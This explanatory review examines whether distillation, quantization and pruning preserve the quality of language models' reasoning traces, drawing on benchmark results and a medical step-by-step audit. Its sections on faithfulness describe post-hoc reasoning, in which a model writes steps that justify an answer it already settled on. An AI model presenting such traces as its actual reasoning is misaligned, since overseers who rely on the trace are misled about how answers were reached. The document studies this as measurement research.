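# Does Correct Reasoning Survive Model Distillation and Compression, and Can It Be Formally Checked?

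## What reasoning traces, distillation and compression are

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a problem that takes several steps, such as an arithmetic word problem, it can write out the steps before it answers. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Early on, users had to request the steps in the prompt. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long trace without being asked. *Stop Overthinking* (Sui, Chuang et al., 2025) attributes this behavior to two kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for right answers.

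Long traces take a lot of computation because the network has to run once for every small piece of text it produces. Sui and colleagues point out that some reasoning models can produce thousands of these pieces to answer a question like "what is 2 plus 3?" Developers therefore look for ways to reduce the memory and computation the network needs. They can train a smaller model on a larger one's output (distillation), store the network's numbers less precisely (quantization) or remove some of the numbers (pruning). All of these methods produce a different network, which is not guaranteed to reason as well as the original.

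### How a model writes a trace

Before a model can process text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The network takes in all the tokens so far and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "4 × 6 =" it might give 0.97 to "24" and spread the rest over everything else. The program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole sequence is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

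p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), it should produce the same trace each time it gets the same question. When it samples tokens instead, the trace can differ on every run, and some traces may be right and others wrong.

A single run of a language model's network performs a fixed amount of computation, however difficult the question is. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that this is why written steps matter, since the model can record a partial result as text and use it in later computation, for as many steps as the problem needs.

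Because of the same dependence, one wrong token can affect everything after it. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) calls the process irrevocable, since under ordinary sampling the model cannot revise a token once the program has drawn it. If the program draws an unlikely token and the trace reads "4 × 6 = 26", then "26" becomes part of the input, and every later distribution is conditional on it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) measures the size of such an error as the gap in log-probability between the token the model rated highest and the token the program drew, and notes that even a small early gap may shift all the distributions that follow.

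A wrong step in a reasoning trace can lead to a wrong answer, but it doesn't have to. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, distinguish three outcomes. The continuation can ignore the error and still reach the right answer, point the error out and fix it, or carry it through to a wrong answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that such models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors", which was a fair description of models at the time. A reasoning model still can't change the tokens it has already written, but it can correct its reasoning by writing "wait, 4 × 6 is 24" on the next line and continuing from there.

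One error may also make others more likely, even in later steps that don't use the wrong number. Much of a model's training consists of predicting the likely next token from the text so far, and a text full of mistakes plausibly continues with more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

### Distillation, quantization and pruning

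Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually larger. The student can learn from text the teacher has written, which requires no access to the teacher's internals, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. These probabilities carry more information per token but are available only to someone who can run the teacher and read them off. With reasoning models, developers commonly have the teacher write many traces and then train the student to reproduce them token by token. DeepSeek made its distilled versions of R1 this way, starting from existing Llama and Qwen models of various sizes. Every weight in the student can change during this training, and in the R1 case none of the weights came from the teacher, so the student resembles the teacher only insofar as it has learned to write like it. The resulting network has far fewer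 weights, and each token costs less to generate.

Quantization stores a network's numbers in fewer bits without changing its layout. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 at 4 bits. With only 4 bits, the program must round each weight to one of at most 16 levels. Developers can also quantize the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it runs, and the cached values it keeps for earlier tokens, which take up more memory as a trace gets longer. In the usual shorthand, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. Quantization is popular largely because it can take so little computation to apply. Developers can quantize a model after training, although *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that taking the lower precision into account during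 training can substantially reduce the loss of accuracy. Storing weights in fewer bits also lets the model generate each token faster, because less data has to move between memory and processor.

Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. Semi-structured pruning imposes a pattern, such as two zeros in every group of four weights, which some chips can exploit. Structured pruning removes whole channels or layers. According to *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), structured pruning makes a network run faster on ordinary hardware but does more damage, so most researchers have turned to the other two kinds. Scattered zeros save little time unless the software and the chip can skip them. In both quantization and pruning, the original model remains available, so one can compare it with the compressed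 model weight by weight.

"Distillation" means different things in different studies. von Rad and colleagues count it as compression only when developers derive the student from the teacher itself, typically by pruning the teacher and then training what is left to imitate the unpruned version. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, also count the R1 students, which began as separate models, and they quantize and prune some of those students. A result about "distilled models" from one study therefore may not apply to the other. The order in which developers combine methods also matters, because each step changes the network that the next step works on.

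These methods alter the network, which changes the probabilities it outputs. The trace changes only when the new probabilities lead the program to draw a different token, which may be a harmless synonym or a wrong digit.

### The answer, the trace and the model

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides a piece of step-by-step reasoning into the question, the trace and the answer. The answer can be correct, and so can the trace, or the model considered as a rule that produces a trace for every possible question. These are three separate properties, and a very small problem is enough to show the difference.

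A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and then sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? A correct trace reads "4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15". The trace "4 × 6 = 26; 26 − 9 = 15" reaches the same answer, but both steps are wrong (26 − 9 is 17) and the two mistakes cancel. A grader that checks only the final number gives both traces full marks. Cobbe and colleagues call such cases false positives, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) also describes them as solutions that automatic grading gets wrong.

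Errors that cancel out are the least likely way for a flawed trace to reach the correct answer. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for judging reasoning one step at a time, illustrates two others. A model can use a remembered fact that the given text does not support but that happens to agree with the expected answer. It can also make a mistake, notice it and recover, leaving the bad steps in the trace before the good ones. On a multiple-choice question, the model can also guess.

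A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. A valid step can still be false. If the bad trace had continued with "26 − 9 = 17", that line would have followed from the line before, but the number of rolls left would still have been wrong. A trace is valid only if every step is valid, starting from the problem as stated.

Suppose a student model has learned in training to answer any question about trays of rolls with "4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15". Its trace for the question above is flawless. If the 4 trays become 5, the model writes the same two lines. Both are still true as arithmetic, but the first no longer follows from the problem, and the right answer is now 21. Even careful inspection of the first trace could not have revealed this fault, because the fault is in the rule the model learned and that trace contains no error.

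A claim about an answer or a trace concerns one question, while a claim about the model concerns every question in some range and, if the program samples, every trace it might draw for each question (or all but a stated small fraction). Testing every case soon becomes impractical. If the three numbers in the baker's problem can each run from 1 to 100, the problem has a million versions with the same wording, though not all of them are sensible. Real models are less crude than the imaginary student, and success on a thousand varied questions is decent evidence about the next one of the same kind. But that evidence is statistical, and it gets weaker as new questions differ more from those in the test.

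### Valid steps and faithful traces

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, whether or not its steps are valid. People who read a trace tend to assume it is faithful, but it may not be.

The baker's problem shows that validity and faithfulness are independent. A model might have seen the question in training and settled on 15 immediately, then written "4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15" because solutions usually look like that. Every step would be valid, but the trace would be unfaithful. Another model might actually use its faulty 26 to work out the next step, and its trace would be faithful even though the arithmetic is wrong. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first pattern post-hoc reasoning, in which the model constructs steps to justify an answer it already had.

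Shen and colleagues define a function f(q, C) that takes a question q and a trace C and returns 1 if the trace is unfaithful to the model's internal process R, and 0 if it is faithful. Nobody can observe R. Reading the trace more closely does not help either, since *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a consistent chain looks the same whether the model reasoned step by step or explained itself after the fact. Researchers therefore usually intervene on the trace. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the trace is poor evidence about the computation. If it changes, the text does influence the answer, though Jia and Mu note that this does not show that the text describes what happened inside the network.

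Lee and Hockenmaier found "faithful" used to mean either agreement with the question and the earlier steps or agreement with the model's internal process. *GRACE* uses the first sense, so a step it labels unfaithful is, in the terms above, invalid. A checker, a program that accepts or rejects steps by fixed logical or arithmetic rules, works only from the text, so it can establish that the steps are valid but not whether they agree with the model's internal process.

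### The benchmarks

Most measurements of what compression does to reasoning rest on a handful of question sets:

- **GSM8K** tests grade-school arithmetic, with word problems that Cobbe and colleagues commissioned from human writers and that take between 2 and 8 steps.
- **MATH-500** tests competition mathematics, on the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held back for evaluation from the larger MATH dataset.
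- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students, in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- **GPQA-Diamond** tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with 198 four-way multiple-choice questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), both expert annotators answered each of them correctly and most skilled non-experts, with web access, did not.
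- **LiveCodeBench** tests programming, and its 2024 paper, *LiveCodeBench*, promises a steady supply of new problems, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training.
- **MedQA** tests medical knowledge and clinical judgement with multiple-choice questions from professional licensing exams.

Standard scoring on all of them ignores the trace and checks only the final answer or, for LiveCodeBench, what the finished program does when it runs. A right answer reveals less on GPQA-Diamond, where blind guessing scores 25%, than on AIME, where it scores almost nothing. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, split across two papers, so a single problem moves a model's score by more than three percentage points.

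### What is lost, and what could be proved

The first question, an empirical one, is what a model's reasoning loses when developers distil, quantize or prune it. Final answers are easy to measure, but they can mislead because two models with the same score may be right on different problems. The written steps are harder to measure because a person or a program has to read them. A smaller model could also keep its answers while its steps get worse.

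Some reasoning traces can be checked mechanically, for example by an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. Someone must first translate each step from ordinary language into a formal one, and a mistake in the translation can make a bad step pass or a good one fail. A successful check applies only to that trace. Proving something about the model requires reasoning about the network's weights and every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tried.

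## How distillation works and how much answer accuracy it transfers

Distillation adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that falls as the student's output becomes more like the teacher's. Common procedures differ in which model generates the training text and in how much information about each token the student gets from the teacher.

### Training on the teacher's text

In the simplest procedure, developers keep the teacher's traces that end in the right answer and train the student to give them a high probability. For a question x and a teacher's trace y of n tokens, including the answer, the loss is

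L = −[log p_S(y₁ | x) + log p_S(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p_S(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p_S is the student's probability. Suppose the teacher wrote "4 × 6 = 24" for the baker's problem. If the student gives "24" a probability of 0.6 at that point, the token adds 0.51 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.97, it adds only 0.03. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, call this the dominant form of distillation for reasoning, because the probabilities of proprietary models are often unavailable and because different model families divide text into different tokens.

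The student trains only on the tokens the teacher sampled. If the teacher gave equal probability to "4 × 6" and "6 × 4", a single trace contains only one of them, and the student needs many traces to learn the other.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Developers who can run the teacher themselves can train the student on the teacher's whole distribution at each position. They usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. Its value depends on which distribution comes first:

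forward KL = Σ p_T(v) · log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

reverse KL = Σ p_S(v) · log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

Here p_T is the teacher's probability, and the sums run over every token v in the vocabulary. Forward KL is large when the student neglects a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL is large when the student favors a token that is unlikely under the teacher. Imagine two students choosing the first number in a solution to the baker's problem, where "5" would be a misreading:

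| | "4" | "6" | "5" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | | |
| Student A | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.68 |
| Student B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Student A no longer writes "6 × 4" but almost never makes a mistake. Student B uses both orders but gets the number of trays wrong one time in five. B is the better imitation by forward KL, while A is better by reverse KL.

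### Scoring text the student wrote

In both procedures so far, the student usually trains on text by the teacher, which contains the teacher's mistakes and none of its own. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the trace and the teacher assigns probabilities to it:

L = average over student traces y of (1/n) · Σₜ KL( p_S(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_T(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

This is the reverse KL at each position t. Computing it over the full vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so developers approximate it. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps only the 16 tokens the student rates highest. *Muted Distillation* (2026) uses only the token the student drew, which gives each token the score log p_T − log p_S. For example, if the student writes "4 × 6 = 26" and gave "26" a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives it 0.001, the score is −5.7, and training makes "26" less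 likely.

The teacher then scores the rest of the trace with "26" already in it, so the student is also trained in what to write after its own mistake. The quality of that training depends on the teacher's probabilities after such a mistake. If the teacher would also continue with "26 − 9 = 17", it will reward the student for doing so. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that researchers must check how reliable the teacher's scores are on student-written text.

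*Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as more robust than training on a fixed dataset. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the source of the training text (student or teacher) and the direction of the KL separately. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion weights into students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. Forward KL gave 71–73% in every configuration, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and was much more sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Student-written text helped on harder versions of the arithmetic task, but the advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

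These losses all reward similarity to the teacher, and none has a term for whether a reasoning step is valid. When developers filter the traces, they usually check only the final answer.

### Scores of the R1 students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, describes six student models that the company fine-tuned on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 8 to 64 sampled attempts per question.

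| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher, 671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama-70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen-32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen-14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama-8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen-7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen-1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

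Every student scores below R1 on every benchmark, but the gap varies widely. The 7B student, about a hundredth of R1's size, trails by 4.5 points on MATH-500 and by 24.3 on AIME, so looking only at MATH-500 would make the loss in accuracy seem very small.

Some of the accuracy is lost because the student is less reliable. When DeepSeek had each model answer every AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, the 7B student's score rose from 55.5% to 83.3% and R1's from 79.8% to 86.7%. So the student can reach most of the answers that its teacher can, but does so much less often in a single attempt.

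### The student before and after

Distillation can greatly improve a student that remains worse than its teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* provides indirect evidence of this for its 32B student. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps instead of distillation. That version scored 47.0 on AIME, while the distilled one scored 72.6, 7 points below the teacher. Unless reinforcement learning made the starting model worse, it scored at most 47.0 before training, so distillation raised its score by more than 25 points.

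The gain is less certain with newer students because many have already been trained extensively in reasoning. Kajitsuka and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks before and after distillation. The students got worse in most configurations. The researchers did not determine the cause, but the possibilities they list include forgetting and a mismatch of style.

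*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH-500 fell from 92.6 to an average of 85.7 after training on correct traces from Qwen3-8B, which scores 95.2. The 7B R1 student rose from 79.6 to 89.7 after training on its own correct traces. But DeepSeek measured 92.8 for that student without the extra training, so part of the ten-point gain may come from learning to finish and format answers in a particular test setup.

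How much distillation helps seems to depend heavily on what the student could already do. When Kajitsuka and colleagues moved to 15 logic and language tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points, distillation helped in most configurations. Distillation can also make a student worse at other tasks, which its score on the trained task may not show. In experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, students trained at the higher learning rate lost 11 to 14 points on seven unrelated benchmarks, while those trained at the lower rate changed by at most 1.3 points.

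### Where a student's sentences come from

A student could imitate its teacher on the training questions but revert to its original behavior on new ones. To test for this, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, had distilled students answer AIME and GPQA-Diamond questions. They computed how probable each sentence in the answers was under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after distillation. They used the geometric mean of each sentence's token probabilities so that long sentences did not score lower just for their length.

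A sentence was attributed to the teacher if it was clearly more probable under the teacher than under the original student, and to the student if the reverse was true. If its probability was similar under the teacher and the original student but different under the distilled student, it was labeled boosted. If all three probabilities were similar, it was labeled shared.

On average, more than 70% of sentences were either teacher sentences or boosted ones, so the students had not simply reverted to their earlier behavior. Teacher sentences were most common early in a trace, where the model analyzes the question and plans, and more common in traces that reached the right answer. In the smaller R1 students, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers, so distillation apparently also strengthens some undesirable behavior.

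These are correlations, but Liu and colleagues also ran a training experiment. For each question, they chose the R1 trace with the most teacher sentences. A Qwen3 student with 4 billion weights trained on these traces averaged 58.7 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.2 when they chose traces at random. Choosing the longest trace gave 57.9, so the origin of the sentences may account for less than a third of the 2.5-point gain.

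### Small students and long traces

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the strongest teacher and the most thorough traces often do not produce the best small student. They trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems. One set of solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that writes long traces and often reconsiders earlier steps, and another came from an ordinary model of the same size that writes short traces. The table gives each Qwen2.5 student's average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

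| Student size | Long traces | Short traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. They suspect that small students lack the mathematical knowledge to follow elaborate reasoning, and cite the smaller gap they found in a 1.5B model specialized in mathematics. Training the 3B student on a mix of one part long traces to four parts short ones raised its score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

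The evidence for an effect of teacher size is weaker. When Li and colleagues compared a 72B teacher with a 3B one, the 0.5B student scored 3.5 points lower with the larger teacher, the 1.5B student scored 0.8 points lower, and the 3B student scored about the same. Differences of this size are fragile because a few AIME problems can shift the average. In the comparison of long and short traces, two AIME problems account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points that separate the two 3B students.

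Kajitsuka and colleagues object that Li and colleagues never compared the students' scores before and after distillation. When they did so, they found that most of these students had got worse, so the experiment largely shows which students declined more. Li and colleagues had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removes one of the main benefits of a strong teacher, its correct solutions to harder problems. Without that filter, Kajitsuka and colleagues saw signs of the gap in 8 of 11 logic and language tasks when they compared large and small teachers, but in only 2 of 10 when they compared long and short traces. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better.

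### Shortening the traces before training

If long traces are hard to learn from and take a lot of compute to produce, developers could shorten them before training students on them. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) tested this with about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large teachers, which other models rewrote at 9 to 21% of their original length. Students trained on the shortened traces wrote traces 3 to 19 times shorter but were less accurate. With Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher, a 9B student scored 86.6% after training on the full traces and 83.4% or 81.7% after training on the shortened ones, depending on which model rewrote them.

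Every student scored higher after training on full traces than on shortened ones. Even one with only 0.8 billion weights scored 53.2% with full traces and at most 50.6% with shortened ones. This seems to conflict with the learnability gap. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Griot and colleagues used almost forty times as many examples as Li and colleagues. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that small students get sharply worse after training on even a little long-trace data, which would fit if they need a large amount before long traces help. The tests also differed, since most of the questions Griot and colleagues used are multiple-choice.

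The smaller students usually did worse when Griot and colleagues replaced each rewritten trace with the full trace cut off at the same length, so the benefit of rewriting did not come from length alone. Training on answers with no trace was worse still, with a best result of 78.1%.

The choice of what to remove matters most in mathematics. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy in mathematics fell steadily as the rewriting departed further from the original order of steps, while on general questions a free rewrite did at least as well as a careful one. They also tested three methods of deleting individual tokens. Two of the methods deleted about 30% of the numbers and mathematical symbols, and students trained on the result did badly. Protecting those tokens removed most of the difference between the methods.

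Lyu and colleagues found that students trained on shortened versions of long traces still produced long traces, which is hard to reconcile with the large reductions in length in *Compress-Distill*. Their study used far fewer long traces than *Compress-Distill*, only several hundred, which may be too few to change the length of a student's output.

### Traces written with the answer in view

When a teacher model repeatedly fails to solve a problem, a common remedy is to show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. The resulting trace ends with the right answer, so it passes the filter that checks final answers.

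Lee and colleagues tested how training on such traces affects a student model. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 mathematics problems twice, once from the problem alone and once with the answer in the prompt and a request to arrive at it. They kept only traces with the right final answer and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, with identical settings. The same model was both teacher and student, so the only planned difference was how the traces were written.

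The copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1 on MATH-500, almost the same as the untrained model's 95.2. The copy trained on traces written with the answer in view scored 78.9, which is 16.2 points lower. The gap was zero on the easiest problems and reached 27.2 points on AIME. The traces written with the answer in view were also shorter, but length did not cause the gap. When Lee and colleagues cut the other traces to the same length, the copy trained on them still scored 95.0.

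An answer filter cannot detect the fault because every trace in both sets ends in the right answer. The sets differ in how the model reached it. A model that can see the answer is prone to post-hoc reasoning, and a student that imitates this learns to state an answer early, which does not help when it does not already have one. In the tests, this student wrote longer traces than the other student and never produced an answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other.

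Two further experiments support this explanation. Lee and colleagues divided the faulty traces by whether the answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning. Students trained on the early-answer traces scored 64.2, and students trained on the rest scored 86.2. When they then deleted the one line in each early-answer trace that first gave the answer, the score rose to 88.8.

The damage also occurs when teacher and student are different models. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points with a Nemotron teacher and 10.2 with a GLM teacher. Qwen3-1.7B lost an average of 6.9 points with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, but this average is very uncertain because the three training runs produced losses of 16.8 and 4.0 points and a gain of 0.2. Lee and colleagues found no clear loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

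Much of the harm comes from asking the teacher to justify the answer. When Lee and colleagues left the answer in the prompt but told the teacher to derive the solution from scratch and give the answer only at the end, the student scored 90.7, recovering 11.8 of the 16.2 points lost. Two more neutral instructions did better still, at 93.7 and 94.3. Leaving the answer out avoids this harm, but then the developer has no traces for problems the teacher cannot solve. Adding answer-guided traces for only those problems still lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.0 points.

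## Errors in the written steps of distilled models

A student's answer scores do not show how distillation changed its reasoning steps, so someone has to judge the steps one at a time, before and after training. Medicine suits this kind of audit because an exam question may have only four possible answers, while a trace defending one of them makes many separate claims about symptoms, mechanisms and other diagnoses. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) carried out such an audit in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* and found that a student's answers improved while its steps got much worse.

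### Judging a medical student's steps

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a student model, Qwen3-8B, on solutions written by a teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The teacher wrote two solutions to each of 10,178 MedQA training questions, all ending in the right answer. They tested the student on 1,273 other questions before and after this training, sampling 64 traces per question and taking the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, and the student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

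To audit the steps, the researchers split the first of the 64 traces for each question into steps and gave them one at a time to another language model, Kimi-K2.6. This judge received the question, the options, the right answer and a single step, without the rest of the trace, so a persuasive overall story could not influence it. Its instructions were to ignore tone and confidence. It labeled each step correct, wrong or uncertain, and one false claim was enough to make a step wrong. The labels show whether a step is true but not whether it follows validly from the earlier steps, since the judge did not have them.

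Excluding uncertain steps, the share of the student's steps that the judge flagged as wrong rose from 30.6% before distillation to 50.3% after. The teacher's rate was 17.3%, so the student's rate moved further from that of the teacher it was learning to imitate. When averaged by question, which gives short traces as much weight as long ones, the increase was 16.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7).

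The distilled student also wrote fewer steps, 7.0 per trace compared with 8.8. Its error rate was higher both because the number of wrong steps over the whole test set rose by about a third, from 3,117 to 4,113, and because the number of correct steps fell from 7,081 to 4,058. The difference does not seem to result from how the program divided the text, because the error rates still differed by 13.4 points when the researchers divided both sets of traces into chunks of whole sentences.

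Two clinical experts also independently labeled 450 steps, 150 each from the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. They did not know which model had written each step or what the judge had decided. Jiang and colleagues weighted the labels to represent all steps of the sampled kinds.

| Who judged the steps | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.3% | 30.6% | 50.3% |
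| Expert 1 | 4.4% | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| Expert 2 | 8.3% | 23.7% | 36.6% |

The experts were more lenient than the judge but ranked the three models in the same order, and both sets of ratings showed an increase of about 13 points. The experts agreed with each other on 81.6% of the steps. At least 87% of the student steps that either expert marked wrong were medically false or clinically critical, rather than just loosely worded.

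Keeping only traces with the right answer would not eliminate the problem. On 784 questions, the audited traces from before and after distillation both reached the right answer, but the judge flagged 22.1% of the steps written before distillation and 37.5% of those written after it. In one example, both versions of the student chose the right option and discussed a wrong one. In discussing the wrong option, the distilled version treated an impaired ability to dilute urine as an impaired ability to concentrate it. This error did not affect the answer because the student rejected that option anyway.

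Part of the increase comes from just 4.3% of the training traces, which the teacher wrote with the answer provided because it kept getting those questions wrong. The same practice had harmed the student models that Lee and colleagues trained on mathematics. When Jiang and colleagues trained another student without these traces, the increase in wrong steps on the first 500 test questions fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points. The traces therefore account for roughly a quarter of the effect, although the confidence interval for their contribution is wide (2.0 to 6.4 points).

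### How answers can improve while steps get worse

Distillation mostly helped the student choose among answers it was already producing. Jiang and colleagues sorted the test questions by how common the right answer had been among the student's 64 samples before distillation, then counted the questions on which the vote changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

| Right answer before distillation | Questions | Change in share of right samples (points) | Votes corrected | Votes lost | Change in step errors (points) |
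|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 951 | −2.2 | 0 | 40 | +15.1 |
| Second | 196 | +28.0 | 123 | 0 | +19.3 |
| Third | 56 | +20.2 | 21 | 0 | +20.4 |
| Fourth | 22 | +27.5 | 8 | 0 | +23.0 |
| Never sampled | 48 | +18.5 | 7 | 0 | +14.0 |

Distillation corrected 159 votes, 123 of them on questions where the right answer had been the runner-up. Suppose the student gave the right answer in 24 of its 64 samples and one particular wrong answer in 30, so the wrong answer won the vote. A gain of 28 percentage points adds about 18 samples, which brings the right answer to 42 and makes it the winner. Voting magnifies such shifts, and across all questions the share of right samples rose by only 4.7 points, half the rise in voted accuracy. Someone who reads a single trace therefore gets less of the benefit.

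The student can do all of this without knowing more medicine. It only has to choose the right one of four options slightly more often, and it can do so despite a false claim in the trace, because the claim may concern a different option or a later step may make up for it. The last column of the table shows that steps got worse by about 15 points even on questions where the student's vote was correct throughout, so the extra errors can't be explained by hard questions it had only just learned to answer.

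The reason the steps got worse is less clear. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable student learns to write like an expert without the knowledge to back up each claim. Their experiment with a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, fits this explanation. The student's voted accuracy rose only to 78.8%, and its step errors rose only to 41.1%. They also tested whether the distilled student picked an answer first and then defended it. Before it started writing, it was less committed to its eventual answer than the original student had been. They did not identify a cause in the training itself.

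The distilled student used hedges such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before, so their frequency gave readers little warning of the overall decline. Hedges were still informative within a trace, where a hedged step was about 23 percentage points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

### Other judges, students and subjects

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. On a random 500 questions, GLM-4-32B flagged 9.7% of steps before distillation and 17.3% afterwards, and Hunyuan-A13B flagged 18.2% and 26.0%. These two smaller models each gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. If all the unjudged steps were correct, the increases would shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points. Kimi-K2.6 left far fewer steps unjudged, and its result hardly changes under the same assumption.

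Showing the judge the right answer could also have biased it against steps that explore other diagnoses. When Jiang and colleagues withheld the answer, the overall increase in errors was still large, from 28.8% to 46.2%. The increase in steps that propose or weigh diagnoses became uncertain, however. With the answer visible, errors had seemed to increase most in these steps, from 31.1% to 61.8%. Without it, they rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the paired difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that errors increase overall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

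The researchers repeated the audit with other student models and other kinds of questions. In the table below, accuracy is measured on one trace per question, and Kimi-K2.6 judged the steps. The MedQA rows use subsets of 500 questions.

| Student | Questions | Right answers, before → after | Wrong steps, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 71.6% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
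| Qwen3-32B | MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |

The larger Qwen3 students also deteriorated, though less than the 8B one. Jiang and colleagues trained each student only once, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between sizes is due to chance. On a second medical exam, MedMCQA, the medically trained Qwen3-8B's step errors also rose, from 32.2% to 49.5%. Its accuracy stayed at about 59%, so the worse steps were not simply a trade-off for better answers.

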